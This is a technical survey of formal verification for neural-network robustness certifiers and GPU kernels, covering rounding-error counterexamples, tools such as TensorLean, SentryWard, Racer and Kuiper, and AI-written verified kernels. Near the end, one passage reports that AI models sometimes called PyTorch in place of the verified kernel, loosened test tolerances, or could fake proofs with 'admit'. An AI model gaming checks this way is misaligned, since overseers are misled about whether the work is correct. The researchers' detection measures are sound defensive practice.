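### Counterexamples to a verified certifier

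Murray developed this theory to repair an existing tool, the robustness checker described in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025). The checker is written in Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier. For each pair of classes, it computes a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the gap between the two classes' scores by at most $Ld$. If the winning class leads every other class by more than $L\varepsilon$ for that pair, every input within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original gets the same answer.

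Tobler and colleagues verified the code because they had found bugs in an earlier, unverified checker by Leino and colleagues. On one specially prepared network, that checker reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at distance 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial inputs for 8,682 of the images it had reported as robust. The checker also certified any output whose scores were all equal.

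The earlier checker estimated the stretch factor of each matrix from below, which can make $L$ too small. The verified checker bounds the factor from above and computes with exact fractions. It certified 95.74% of the images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, at distance 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified checker. The proof takes some standard facts about vectors and matrices as axioms and assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic.

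$L$ usually overstates how sensitive a network is, but Murray showed that the slack this leaves is not enough to cover rounding. A search found 30 counterexamples for each of three image classifiers in each of float16, float32 and float64. Each pairs a certified input with a second one, within the certified distance, that the running network puts in a different class. Murray confirmed all of them with exact fractions. In float32 the distances were far too small to matter in practice, but they grew as the precision fell.

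A second experiment produced counterexamples at the distances normally used for the datasets tested. Murray added a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer (a million for the digit classifier) and chose the output layer's constants to cancel it. Float32 numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so this erases most of the detail in the neurons' values. The certificates failed for 24 test images of digits, 204 of clothing and 370 from CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Every counterexample was an ordinary 8-bit image. The Dafny proof covers only networks without such constants, but adding them does not invalidate $L$.

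### The repaired certificate

The Lipschitz argument works only for the exact network, because the output of the floating-point network moves in small jumps. Murray therefore splits the argument into three steps. Start with the computed margin at $x$, the lead of the winning class over another. The exact margin at $x$ is smaller by at most $E_x$. The exact margin at any nearby input is smaller again by at most $L\varepsilon$. The computed margin at that input is smaller by at most another $E_{\text{ball}}$. The answer is robust if, for every competing class,

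$$\hat m(x) - L\varepsilon - E_x - E_{\text{ball}} > 0.$$

Both error terms come from the layer-by-layer recursion, with a final step for the difference between two scores.

The certificate must also rule out overflow for every input within $\varepsilon$. For each layer, take the largest row of the weight matrix, measured as a vector, and multiply its length by $r_{\ell-1} + D_{\ell-1}$. The result, $S_\ell$, bounds the sum of the absolute products in every dot product of the layer. Nothing overflows if

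$$S_\ell\,(1+u)^n + \max_i |b_i| + \text{(underflow)}$$

stays below the largest finite number and no single product can exceed that number. The check for one layer uses the error bound from the layer before, and its success justifies the error bound for the current layer, so the two calculations advance through the network together.

Murray proved the theory in Rocq on top of LAProof, assuming ten axioms about the spectral norm. According to an earlier version of the paper, Claude Code wrote the formal proofs, about 9,000 lines, over several weeks, and Murray audited the definitions and main statements. The program that issues the certificates is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Its exact-arithmetic part reproduces the outputs of the Dafny checker on the three image classifiers. The paper's argument about rounding holds for any order of addition, but the Rocq proof covers only sums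 computed from left to right.

The Rocq proof also assumes that subnormal numbers work as the standard requires. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces them with zero in float32 and ran the networks with numpy instead. An appendix extends the theory to programs that replace subnormals with zero by enlarging the underflow terms, but this extension has no machine-checked proof.

The repaired checker rejected every counterexample. The next table gives the percentage of test inputs it certified for six networks in float32. HIGGS is a set of particle-physics measurements, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits.

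| Network | Distance $\varepsilon$ | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS-1024 | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

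The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half its certificates, while the EMNIST-ByClass network, with the same hidden layers, loses about one percentage point. Rounding error grows with the norm of the input vector, and the main difference between the two is that this norm is 207 times $\varepsilon$ for CIFAR-10 and 35 times $\varepsilon$ for EMNIST-ByClass. Width also matters. When Murray widened the HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer, the loss of certificates rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points.

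The last column uses a second run of the network in float64. Adding the measured distance between the two runs to a proved bound on the float64 run's error gives a tighter bound on the float32 error at that input than the recursion does. The float64 run also gives better estimates of how large the values in each layer can become.

Certification takes a few milliseconds per input, after at most about three minutes of preparation per network. Allowing for rounding did not reduce the number of certificates in float64, but in float16 the checker certified nothing. It also certified nothing at the usual distances for the networks with the large added constants, though their certificates had failed for only some of the test images.

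### Worst-case and probabilistic bounds

Such bounds may be too loose for deep networks, because rounding errors partly cancel but a worst-case bound adds them as if they all went in the same direction. *LAMP* (2026), a paper on running language models in mixed precision, notes that worst-case bounds grow exponentially with depth. If each of 100 layers could double an error, one made in the first layer could grow by a factor of $2^{99}$, about $6 \times 10^{29}$. Running the network in float64 would offset only 29 of those doublings, because float64's unit roundoff is $2^{29}$ times smaller than float32's. *LAMP* instead controls the error made at each step, which is easier but does not by itself bound the error of the final output.

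How a tool adds up the errors also matters. Murray tested GPUPoly, a robustness verifier whose analysis allows for rounding at every multiplication. In float32 mode, it verified at most 0.02% of the test images on four of the five image networks. The figures in the table are much better, but those networks have at most twelve hidden layers, and their training kept $L$ small.

Probabilistic error analysis replaces the worst case with a likely one. Suppose that the individual rounding errors are independent and zero on average. A sum of $n$ such errors typically grows like $\sqrt{n}\,u$ instead of $nu$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent bounded variables,

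$$\Pr\Big(\Big|\sum_{k=1}^{n} \delta_k\Big| \ge \lambda\sqrt{n}\,u\Big) \le 2e^{-\lambda^2/2}.$$

For $n = 4096$ and $\lambda = 10$, the factor for a dot product in float32 falls from 0.00024 to 0.000038. In float16 it falls from 6.4 to about 0.37, so the bound becomes informative. The probability that any of the 4,096 products exceeds its bound is less than $10^{-17}$. In bfloat16 the factor is still about 12.

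*Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024) applies both methods to matrix products on GPU matrix units. It argues that worst-case analysis greatly overestimates the error of large low-precision computations and so leads engineers to use more precision than they need.

The assumption about the errors can fail. A deterministic program makes the same rounding errors every time it receives the same input, and those errors can be strongly related. When a float16 program adds 4,096 ones, every addition after the total reaches 2,048 loses exactly 1. On every run, the final error is half the sum of the absolute products, which exceeds the supposedly near-certain bound of 0.37 times that sum.

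Stochastic rounding makes the average error zero. It rounds up or down at random and is more likely to choose the nearer number, so adding 1 to 2,048 in float16 gives 2,048 or 2,050 with equal probability. Real hardware uses a limited number of random bits, which leaves a small bias, and *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding* (2024) addresses that case. Because the program's output depends on the random bits, a bit-exact comparison must also hold those bits fixed.

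With ordinary rounding, a probabilistic bound can help an engineer choose a format, but it cannot supply the $t$ in a theorem about every input. This matters most when an attacker can search for inputs with unlucky rounding errors, as Jia and Rinard did.

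## Checking compiled GPU kernels against a tensor specification

A rounding bound for a dot product applies to a GPU kernel only if the kernel computes that dot product. This is hard to see in a fast kernel, which splits each sum among threads, copies data while it computes, and reuses the same memory many times. Several recent tools check such kernels after compilation to PTX. Developers can keep their existing code, whereas other approaches make them write a kernel together with its proof. A single tool can also check kernels written in any language that compiles to PTX, such as CUDA or the Python-based Triton.

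Researchers from Columbia University and the security company CertiK introduced one of these tools, TensorLean, in November 2026. It proves that a compiled kernel has no data races, terminates, produces output within a stated tolerance of the specification, and leaves all other memory unchanged.

### A specification in five parts

Developers write the specification in Lean, using PyTorch's names for tensor operations, so `A @ B` means a matrix product. Sutter lists five parts, which might contain the following for a product with $n$ columns.

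| Part | Possible content for a matrix product |
|---|---|
| `spec_math` | $C$ equals `A @ B` |
| `spec_mut` | the kernel may change only $C$ |
| `spec_layout` | entry $(i, j)$ of $C$ has position $i \cdot n + j$ in memory |
| `spec_tol` | how far each entry of $C$ may lie from the formula |
| `requires` | the sizes of $A$ and $B$ match, and $C$ overlaps neither |

The formula is separate from the layout, so it can serve several kernels that arrange their matrices differently. TensorLean turns the specification into a statement about PTX memory addresses, and a parser of about 1,800 lines reads the compiled kernel into Lean. The specifications for all the kernels in its evaluation total 10,278 lines, compared with 151,285 lines of kernel source. Developers can add assertions to the source code to help with a proof. TensorLean proves each assertion once and can then use it in the rest of the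 proof.

### How race freedom makes a parallel kernel sequential

A kernel's threads can interleave in an enormous number of ways, and a proof has to cover all of them. A small example shows how to do this without checking each one. Two threads compute the dot product of $w = (1, 2, 3, 4)$ and $x = (5, 6, 7, 8)$ in two tiles of two terms each. The products are 5, 12, 21 and 32, which sum to 70.

```
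acc = 0                               // belongs to thread 0
for i in 0, 1:                        // one tile per pass
    s[t] = w[2*i + t] * x[2*i + t]    // t is the thread's number, 0 or 1
    barrier A
    if t == 0: acc = acc + s[0] + s[1]
    barrier B
```

Both threads can access the array `s`, and neither can pass a barrier until both have reached it. We can look for races with a happens-before graph, which has a node for every read and write. An arrow goes from one node to another if the first must happen before the second, either because one thread does them in that order or because a barrier separates them. Two conflicting accesses (to the same location, with at least one write) race if no path of arrows connects them.

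In the example, thread 1 writes `s[1]`, and a path through barrier A leads from there to thread 0's read of `s[1]`. Another path, through barrier B, leads from that read to thread 1's next write. The same holds for every other conflicting pair, so the kernel has no races. The threads may still write their own cells of `s` in either order, but this has no effect on the result. Every read therefore returns the same value under every schedule, and a proof can use any one order that follows the arrows:

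$$s_0 = 5,\quad s_1 = 12,\quad \mathrm{acc} = 17,\quad s_0 = 21,\quad s_1 = 32,\quad \mathrm{acc} = 70.$$

With 128 threads instead of two, the writes before each barrier A could happen in $128!$ orders, and the same argument would cover them all.

Without barrier B, thread 1 can move on to the second tile and write 32 to `s[1]` before thread 0 has read the 12. Thread 0 then adds $5 + 32$ for the first tile and $21 + 32$ for the second, which gives 90. A test would rarely show this, because thread 0 usually finishes its short read before thread 1 has loaded and multiplied the next pair.

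TensorLean builds a happens-before graph from the PTX and uses it to prove race freedom and termination. According to Sutter, these proofs treat thread blocks, threads and loop iterations symbolically, so they do not have to list each one.

### A missing barrier in FlashMLA

*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam et al., 2026) describes a verifier that found the same kind of mistake in FlashMLA, a library of attention kernels. The faulty kernel processes its input in blocks. Threads 0 and 64 handle the same row of scores, and after each block they compare their maximum scores so far. Thread 0 writes its maximum to cell 0 of a shared buffer, and thread 64 writes its maximum to cell 64. Both threads wait at a barrier, then each reads the other's cell. After the last block, the threads reuse the buffer to exchange sums.

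A barrier at the start of each pass protects the buffer during the loop, but no barrier separates the last read in the loop from the first write after it. Thread 0 can therefore overwrite its maximum with a sum before thread 64 reads the maximum, and thread 64 then uses the sum as a score.

On an NVIDIA B200, the kernel passed all 1,534 of its test cases. When Wu and colleagues inserted a delay before the final read, 637 cases gave wrong outputs. After they added one barrier, all 1,534 passed even with the delay. FlashMLA's developers confirmed the bug and fixed it. The race that TensorLean found in FlashAttention-4 had gone undetected in testing in the same way.

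### From memory to a formula

Once one order can represent all of them, the verifier can run the kernel symbolically, with variables in place of numbers. In the example, `s[0]` first holds $w_0x_0$ and `s[1]` holds $w_1x_1$. By the end, `acc` holds $w_0x_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$, an expression in the inputs alone, with no reference to the shared array.

Writing out every term would be slow for a sum of thousands. Wu and colleagues keep such sums in compact form, so their verifier has to show that

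$$\sum_{i=0}^{1}\sum_{t=0}^{1} w_{2i+t}\,x_{2i+t} \;=\; \sum_{k=0}^{3} w_k\,x_k.$$

The terms match if $k = 2i + t$, but the kernel must also use each $k$ exactly once. The verifier checks this with generating functions, here polynomials where $z^k$ stands for index $k$. The kernel's indices give $(1 + z^2)(1 + z) = 1 + z + z^2 + z^3$, which matches the specification's polynomial. If the programmer had written `i + t` instead of `2*i + t`, the kernel's polynomial would be $(1 + z)^2 = 1 + 2z + z^2$, so the kernel would use term 1 twice and omit term 3.

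Attention needs a more complicated invariant. For scores $z_j$ and values $v_j$, it computes the weighted average

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{z_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Programs normally subtract the largest score from every $z_j$ first, but FlashAttention reads the scores in tiles, so it doesn't know the largest one in advance. It uses a method called online softmax, which keeps a running maximum $m$, a running sum $\ell$ of exponentials and a running weighted sum $o$. For each new score $z$ and value $v$, it computes

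$$m' = \max(m, z), \qquad \ell' = e^{m-m'}\ell + e^{z-m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'}o + e^{z-m'}v.$$

The invariant is that, over the scores read so far, $m$ is the maximum, $\ell = \sum_j e^{z_j - m}$ and $o = \sum_j e^{z_j - m} v_j$. It still holds after the next score, when the maximum becomes $m'$, because $e^{m-m'}e^{z_j-m} = e^{z_j-m'}$, so multiplying $\ell$ and $o$ by $e^{m-m'}$ corrects all the earlier terms. At the end, the kernel returns $o/\ell$, where the factor $e^{-m}$ cancels and leaves the weighted average of the $v_j$.

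TensorLean finds closed forms for such loops by working over semirings, number systems with an addition and a multiplication that obey the distributive law but need not allow subtraction. The maximum can serve as the addition and ordinary addition as the multiplication, because $a + \max(b, c) = \max(a + b,\, a + c)$. A running maximum and a running sum then follow the same pattern. Sutter reports that each loop needs only one query to an SMT solver. Wu and colleagues' verifier instead uses fixed invariants for online softmax and a few similar patterns, and it cannot handle other loops of this kind.

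### Which tolerance the proof establishes

TensorLean's online softmax proof relies on $e^a e^b = e^{a+b}$, but only in the part that assumes exact arithmetic, because the identity fails in floating point. The separately proved bound on rounding error must stay within the tolerance in `spec_tol`. Each specification sets its own tolerance, and a loose enough one would make the guarantee useless, so it is worth checking before relying on a proof.

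A fixed relative tolerance is a poor choice. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for checking the outputs of commercial language-model services, points out that the relative error of a correct matrix product can exceed any such tolerance when its terms nearly cancel. The tolerance has to grow with the sizes of the terms, as the error bound for a dot product does.

Attention has a further problem with underflow. *FlashProve-Next* gives an example with 1,025 positions. The first has score 0 and value 0, and each of the others has score −104.5 and value $2^{60}$. The exact output is about $2^{-80.76}$, or $5 \times 10^{-25}$. But $e^{-104.5}$ is about $2^{-150.8}$, which float32 rounds to zero, so a correctly written FlashAttention kernel returns 0. The relative error is 100%, even though the absolute error is tiny. An error bound equal to a few units of roundoff times the exact answer would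 therefore be false here, and a sound bound needs an added term for exponentials that underflow.

### What TensorLean proved and what it trusts

TensorLean's developers checked 149 compiled kernel instances, including every kernel in FlashAttention-2, -3 and -4 and in DeepGEMM, a matrix-multiplication library. They ran the checks on a 16-core workstation, using PTX for three generations of NVIDIA GPU (A100, H100 and B200). TensorLean proved all four properties for 83 instances. The other 66 led the developers to 38 bugs, which they reported to the projects concerned.

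| Project | Bugs |
|---|---|
| FlashAttention | 23 |
| Liger Kernel | 7 |
| TileOPs | 3 |
| TileLang | 2 |
| DeepGEMM | 2 |
| Triton | 1 |

Of the 102 FlashAttention instances, 56 passed, and the other 46 all failed because of bugs in the source. Half of the 38 bugs involved invalid memory accesses, 13 were numerical and seven were data races, with some bugs in more than one category. Two were miscompilations of correct source code, which a proof about the source would have missed.

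TensorLean's trusted base has the same parts as that of Koska and colleagues, from the specification down to NVIDIA's compiler and the GPU with its matrix units. It also includes Z3 and cvc5 wherever either solver gives an answer without a proof that Lean can check.

### Barriers that open too early

On recent GPUs, a thread can start copying a tile on one hardware unit and multiplying it on another, then continue without waiting for either to finish. A thread can therefore race with itself if it starts a multiplication and reads the result before the multiplication finishes. Many kernels also assign different jobs to different warps (groups of 32 threads), with a producer warp starting copies while a consumer warp starts multiplications. Wu and colleagues designed SentryWard for these "warp-specialized" kernels.

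Such kernels use a barrier with two counters, one for the threads that have yet to arrive and one for the data that has yet to arrive. The barrier opens when both reach zero. Suppose the thread counter starts at one and the producer loads tiles A and B of 100 numbers each. As it arrives at the barrier, the producer adds 100 to the data counter. It then starts copying A, adds another 100 to the counter, and starts copying B. The copies can finish at different times.

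| Event | Counters if A finishes late | Event | Counters if A finishes early |
|---|---|---|---|
| producer arrives, announces A | 0 threads, 100 numbers | producer arrives, announces A | 0 threads, 100 numbers |
| producer announces B | 0 threads, 200 numbers | copy of A finishes | 0 threads, 0 numbers: barrier opens |
| copy of A finishes | 0 threads, 100 numbers | producer announces B | too late |
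| copy of B finishes | 0 threads, 0 numbers: barrier opens | copy of B finishes | too late |

If A finishes early, the barrier opens before B has arrived, and the multiplication may read old data from B's buffer. The producer can prevent this by announcing all 200 numbers at once.

This also complicates the happens-before graph, because the arrows now depend on which updates the barrier counted before it opened. SentryWard simulates the kernel once, records which updates counted toward each opening, and checks that every other schedule would produce the same assignment. For each opening, for example, it searches for a smaller set of updates that could happen first and bring both counters to zero. Wu and colleagues prove that, within their model, a kernel passes these checks exactly when all schedules produce the same assignment. If it passes, one graph describes every schedule, and the verifier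 can check for races and compare the output with a PyTorch reference.

In tests on 189 kernel configurations from 12 libraries and compilers, SentryWard verified 105, in a median time of 14.9 seconds, and flagged 64 for possible errors in synchronization or memory use. It could not handle 17 because their control flow depended on data, and one exceeded its resource limit. It failed to prove the last two equivalent to their references, and both kernels turned out to be wrong when inspected manually.

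A flagged kernel may still give correct answers. In an example from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of matrix kernels, threads do not wait for their reads from a block of memory to finish before signaling that it can be released. NVIDIA's compiler happened to insert the missing wait, so the machine code was correct, but nothing in the program guaranteed the wait.

SentryWard can also show that a kernel synchronizes more than it needs to. Wu and colleagues took 95 kernels that passed the safety checks, removed waits and barriers one at a time, and kept each change if the kernel still passed. This removed 37.7% of the synchronization steps that the kernels executed. Among the 83 kernels that changed, running time fell by a median of 1% and a maximum of 15%.

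### When a write becomes visible

SentryWard assumes that every write is visible to all threads as soon as it happens. On a real GPU, a thread can read an old value after another thread has written a new one. The PTX memory model defines which writes a read may return.

Koska and colleagues explain how a barrier orders memory accesses with two threads and a variable `x` that starts at 0. Thread 0 writes 1 to `x`, both threads wait at a barrier, and thread 1 reads `x`. Program order places the write before thread 0's arrival at the barrier and the read after thread 1's departure from it. The barrier "synchronizes" the arrival with the departure, which completes a chain from the write to the read. The memory model's causality rule then forbids the read from returning 0. Without the barrier there is no chain, and the read may return 0 or 1.

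A program often needs a special fence instruction, as well as a barrier, to order memory accesses made by different routes, which the PTX manual calls proxies. The unit that copies tiles uses a different proxy from ordinary instructions. *Race conditions in persistent kernels*, a post on the PyTorch developers' forum, describes kernels that repeatedly loaded tiles with this unit. Some had no fence between reading one tile and loading the next over it, and occasionally produced wrong outputs. Each thread has to execute the fence before the barrier, because the fence covers only that thread's own accesses.

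SentryWard does not check fences, so it could accept a kernel with this bug, whereas Koska and colleagues' model requires the fence. Earlier tools tended to handle either large programs or weak memory, but not both. Heljanko notes in *Unified GPU Analysis* (2025) that the race checker GPUVerify has no weak memory model. Tools built on the modeling language Alloy have one, but can only handle litmus tests, which are programs of a few instructions.

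Koska and colleagues first let every read return any value, which makes each thread an ordinary sequential program that they can analyze by itself. They then discard every combination of thread runs that breaks a rule of the memory model, and prove that each remaining complete run gives the right output, so they don't need to find one sequential order. If their model were too strict by mistake, it might rule out every run and make the theorem vacuously true, so they also prove that at least one complete run exists for every permitted launch.

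Koska and colleagues needed 34,034 lines of proof to achieve this generality for their nine PTX programs, which have 454 instructions in total. That is about 75 lines per instruction. Half of the lines concern a single matrix-multiplication kernel of 98 instructions, which loads its tiles asynchronously. AI models helped write the proofs, and Lean checked them. The researchers wrote the PTX by hand to keep it simple, whereas TensorLean and SentryWard work on compiler output.

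The memory model is also why Koska and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that a kernel never reaches an undefined operation. Suppose that `x` and `y` start at 0. Thread 0 reads `x`, performs an undefined operation if the value is 1, and then writes 1 to `y`. Thread 1 copies `y` to `x`. The compiler may move thread 0's write ahead of its read, so thread 1 can copy the 1 to `x` before thread 0 reads `x`. Thread 0 then performs the undefined operation. It could not do so if it followed its program in order, because `x` would stay 0 until thread 0 had passed the test.

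### Comparing two kernels without a tolerance

Other tools compare a kernel with a second program instead of a specification in Lean. Volta, from 2025, was an early example. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) uses the same idea mainly to find bugs. It runs both programs symbolically and subtracts one program's output formulas from the other's. If a computer algebra system simplifies every difference to zero, the programs are equivalent. If it cannot, Racer looks for an input on which they differ, and returns "unknown" if it finds none.

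Because the formulas are exact, Racer can find errors too small for a test to distinguish from rounding. One such error was in the kernel library FlagGems. Its normalization kernel stores $r = 1/\sqrt{\mathrm{var} + \epsilon}$, where $\mathrm{var}$ is the variance and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To recover the variance, the kernel should compute $1/r^2 - \epsilon$, but it computed $1/r^2 + \epsilon$. If the variance is 0.5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.00001, it returns 0.50002. This result can pass a test that allows for ordinary rounding error, but the symbolic formulas differ by $2\epsilon$.

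Vu and Tan checked 2,408 kernels and found 82 bugs, 76 of them new. They judged that comparing outputs within a tolerance could expose only 47 of the 82, even with tests of every possible tensor input. NVIDIA's checking tool detected 18 and Volta detected nine. However, Racer had helped to find all 82, so the comparison leaves out any bugs that the other tools catch and Racer misses.

| | Volta | Racer | SentryWard | Koska and colleagues |
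|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous operations | no, only synchronous matrix operations and ordinary barriers | copies | copies, matrix operations and barriers that count data | copies and matrix operations, but not those of the newest GPUs |
| Control flow that depends on data | no | some | no | yes |
| Memory model | part of PTX's | accesses ordered by barriers and completed copies | every write visible at once | most of PTX's, including fences |
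| Automation | automatic | automatic, with some "unknown" results | automatic | proofs written for each kernel |

Racer, SentryWard and Koska and colleagues' model all treat floating-point numbers as real numbers, so none of them bounds rounding error, as TensorLean does.

One of Koska and colleagues' examples is a small kernel that the automatic tools cannot handle. Two threads each add 1 to a shared counter with an atomic instruction, which no other thread can interrupt and which returns the old value. The thread that receives 0 writes 1 to `x`, and the one that receives 1 writes 2 to `y`. Either thread can come first, but the final memory is always the same. Large kernels use this pattern to hand out work. The kernel has only 15 instructions, yet Volta and SentryWard exclude it because its branches depend on a value read at run time, and Racer rejects any use of the value that an atomic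 instruction returns. Koska and colleagues proved it correct in 876 lines.

Racer and SentryWard also need fixed tensor sizes and a fixed number of threads. If SentryWard verifies a matrix product for one set of sizes, the result holds for any values in the matrices but not for other sizes. A kernel that fails only when the last tile is incomplete can pass at every size that is a multiple of the tile size. Koska and colleagues' simplest matrix-multiplication proof covers all sizes, including sums with no terms.

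## Writing GPU kernels together with their proofs

To prove a kernel correct, the tools in the previous section must infer from the finished code which thread writes which cell and what each barrier protects. A programmer can instead state these facts while writing the kernel, in a form that a verifier checks before the code reaches a GPU. This makes the proof easier to find, and a single proof can cover many array sizes. But somebody has to write the kernel, or at least its annotations, in a language the verifier supports.

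### Threads that own memory

Kuiper, which Martínez and colleagues presented at the PLDI conference in June 2026, is the most complete system of this kind. Programmers write kernels in a C-like language inside F*, and Kuiper translates them into CUDA. The proofs use separation logic, in which a statement about memory is also a permission to use it. For example, $c[3] \mapsto 7$ means that the current thread owns cell 3 of array $c$ and that the cell contains 7. The symbol $*$ joins statements about separate pieces of memory. A proof can divide a permission into fractions. Any fraction allows reading, but writing requires the whole permission.

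Take a kernel in which thread $i$ of $n$ computes $c[i] = a[i] + b[i]$, and write $A$ and $B$ for the values in $a$ and $b$. Thread $i$ starts with the permissions

$$P_i:\quad a \overset{1/n}{\mapsto} A \;*\; b \overset{1/n}{\mapsto} B \;*\; c[i] \mapsto \text{any value}$$

and has to end with

$$Q_i:\quad a \overset{1/n}{\mapsto} A \;*\; b \overset{1/n}{\mapsto} B \;*\; c[i] \mapsto A_i + B_i.$$

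The proof for one thread is short. It shows that the thread is allowed to read both inputs and write its own output cell, and that the assignment stores the correct sum in that cell. Because $i$ is a variable, the proof covers every thread.

A rule for launches extends the result to the whole kernel. If each thread $i$ turns $P_i$ into $Q_i$, the launch turns $P_0 * \dots * P_{n-1}$ into $Q_0 * \dots * Q_{n-1}$. The programmer must prove that the permissions for the full arrays divide into the $P_i$, and that the $Q_i$ combine into a statement about full arrays. Here, the $n$ shares of $a$ and $b$ add up to whole permissions again, and the cells of $c$ form an array equal to $A + B$.

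Common mistakes make some step of this argument impossible. If every thread writes to `c[0]`, all but one lack permission. If the launch starts too few threads, no $Q_i$ covers the last cells. If it starts too many, there are no cells left to give the extra threads. Kuiper also records where memory is located, so code on the CPU can hold a permission for an array on the GPU and pass it to a kernel, but cannot read the array.

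At a barrier, each thread hands in some permissions and receives others. The programmer proves that the permissions handed in cover those given out, and does not have to consider how the threads might interleave. In the two-thread dot product of the previous section, thread 1 gives up its permission for `s[1]` at barrier A so that thread 0 can read it, and gets it back at barrier B. Without barrier B, thread 1 would have no permission for its next write to `s[1]`, so the proof would fail at that write.

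Atomic instructions need a different argument because several threads share one memory location. Martínez and colleagues verified a kernel in which each thread atomically adds one array element to a common total. Their proof gives every element a flag that exists only in the proof, and its invariant is that the total equals the sum of the elements whose flags are set. Each thread adds its element and sets its flag in one step, so the invariant holds whatever order the threads run in. When all the threads have finished, every flag is set, so the total is the sum of the whole array.

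### What the proof covers in floating point

Most Kuiper kernels work for any number type. For integers, the theorems are exact. For floating-point numbers, many of them use a relation $x \approx r$ between a computed number $x$ and a real number $r$, with rules such as

$$x \approx r \text{ and } y \approx s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x + y \approx r + s \text{ and } xy \approx rs.$$

The rules do not bound the distance between $x$ and $r$. They would all hold even if every float were related to every real number, so a theorem with $\approx$ does not by itself exclude any output. The guarantee comes from the same code also working for exact real numbers, where the result must be right. This is the exact-arithmetic guarantee of the first section, so it gives no value for the error bound $t$.

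Kuiper's GPU model has two gaps. CUDA requires the threads of a block to wait at the same barrier instruction, so a program with one barrier in each branch of an `if` is wrong when threads take different branches. Kuiper checks how many barriers each thread passes, but not whether the threads pass the same ones. CUDA also requires all 32 threads of a warp to take part in a matrix-unit instruction, and Kuiper does not check this.

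### Size and speed

Martínez and colleagues verified several matrix products, two kinds of reduction (which combine an array into one value), a dot product, a stencil (which computes each cell from its neighbors) and softmax. The simplest matrix product takes 393 lines of code and proof to produce 41 lines of CUDA, and the version for matrix units takes 2,738 lines to produce 137. Kuiper, its libraries and the kernels total about 42,000 lines.

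The next table gives the speed of two kernels on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, in trillions of operations per second. The handwritten programs use the same algorithms and settings as Kuiper's, and cuBLAS is NVIDIA's closed-source library.

| Kernel | GPU | Kuiper | Handwritten | cuBLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without matrix units | RTX 3050 | 4.69 | 4.70 | 4.19 |
| Without matrix units | A6000 | 20.52 | 20.59 | 23.81 |
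| Without matrix units | A100 | 17.51 | 17.59 | 18.84 |
| With matrix units | RTX 3050 | 21.39 | 19.61 | 24.44 |
| With matrix units | A6000 | 88.45 | 91.52 | 113.22 |
| With matrix units | A100 | 103.54 | 105.79 | 260.24 |

Verification barely affected speed, since Kuiper's code is never more than about 3% slower than the handwritten version. Kuiper's code is much slower than cuBLAS on the A100 because of its algorithm. Martínez and colleagues attribute the gap to missing features such as asynchronous copies, which Kuiper did not yet support.

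A proof that covers every permitted tile size also helps with tuning, because the best sizes differ between GPUs and programmers usually find them by trial. Martínez and colleagues ran 716 configurations of the matrix-unit kernel, all covered by one proof. The fastest was 1.96 times as fast as the median and 9.23 times as fast as the slowest.

### Kernels that AI models write in Kuiper

AI models can now do much of the work of writing a verified kernel, which can take more than 2,000 lines. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) uses KernelBench, a collection of 250 PyTorch programs for which a language model has to write fast GPU code. The benchmark's first level has 100 tasks, most of them single operations such as a matrix product or a convolution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, with a human reviewer, produced verified Kuiper kernels for all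 100.

The models wrote a kernel and ran KernelBench's tests, which are weak but easy to run, before writing the specification and the proof. Most of the effort went into reusable parts. One verified routine applies a function to each pair of elements, and another adds up the results. With these two routines, mean squared error and three similar loss functions took about 60 lines each.

The verifier still accepts without proof a few claims about which memory is visible to which threads. Small pieces of unverified CPU code start the kernels. The kernels are also slower than hand-tuned CUDA.

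Only a minority of the kernels have an exact floating-point specification (14 according to the paper's text, 22 according to its appendix). The others use $\approx$, which guarantees little about accuracy. For one task, two versions of a kernel satisfy the same Kuiper specification. On sums of about a million terms, the version that added from left to right differed from PyTorch by as much as 53.5. The other used Kahan summation, which keeps track of the digits lost to rounding, and differed by about 0.03.

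Early on, some of the models' solutions also called PyTorch instead of the verified kernel, and others loosened the tolerances in their test scripts. A model can fake a proof too, using F*'s `admit` command, which accepts any claim without proof. Martínez and Sorensen therefore search each file for such commands, and a person reviews the kernel and its specification.

### Proving ordinary CUDA over float32

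In an October 2026 paper, Browne and colleagues let the model write ordinary CUDA and prove two things about it separately. One proof, in Lean, shows that the kernel computes the same float32 results as the PyTorch program, and the other shows that the kernel is safe.

For the Lean proof, a translator with fixed rules turns the PyTorch graph into a TorchLean graph, which already has a defined meaning. A second translator turns the CUDA kernel into a sequential program in Velvet, a Lean library for proofs about code with loops and assignments. This translator replaces the parallel threads with loops and treats each stretch of code between barriers as a separate phase. The SMT solver cvc5 then tries to prove that the Velvet program and the TorchLean graph agree. If cvc5 fails, a second AI agent has five minutes to find a proof or explain why the kernel is wrong.

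The safety proof uses VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs that tracks permissions much as Kuiper does. The model writes them as comments in the CUDA code. For example,

```
//@ requires Perm(c[blockDim.x*blockIdx.x + threadIdx.x], write);
```

gives each thread the right to write to the cell with its own number. VerCors checks that the permissions for any cell never add up to more than one whole, which rules out data races, and that every access stays within its array.

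Browne and colleagues chose 30 KernelBench problems that their translators could handle and gave each model up to five attempts per problem. The table shows the number of problems solved. "Both" means the same kernel passed both checks.

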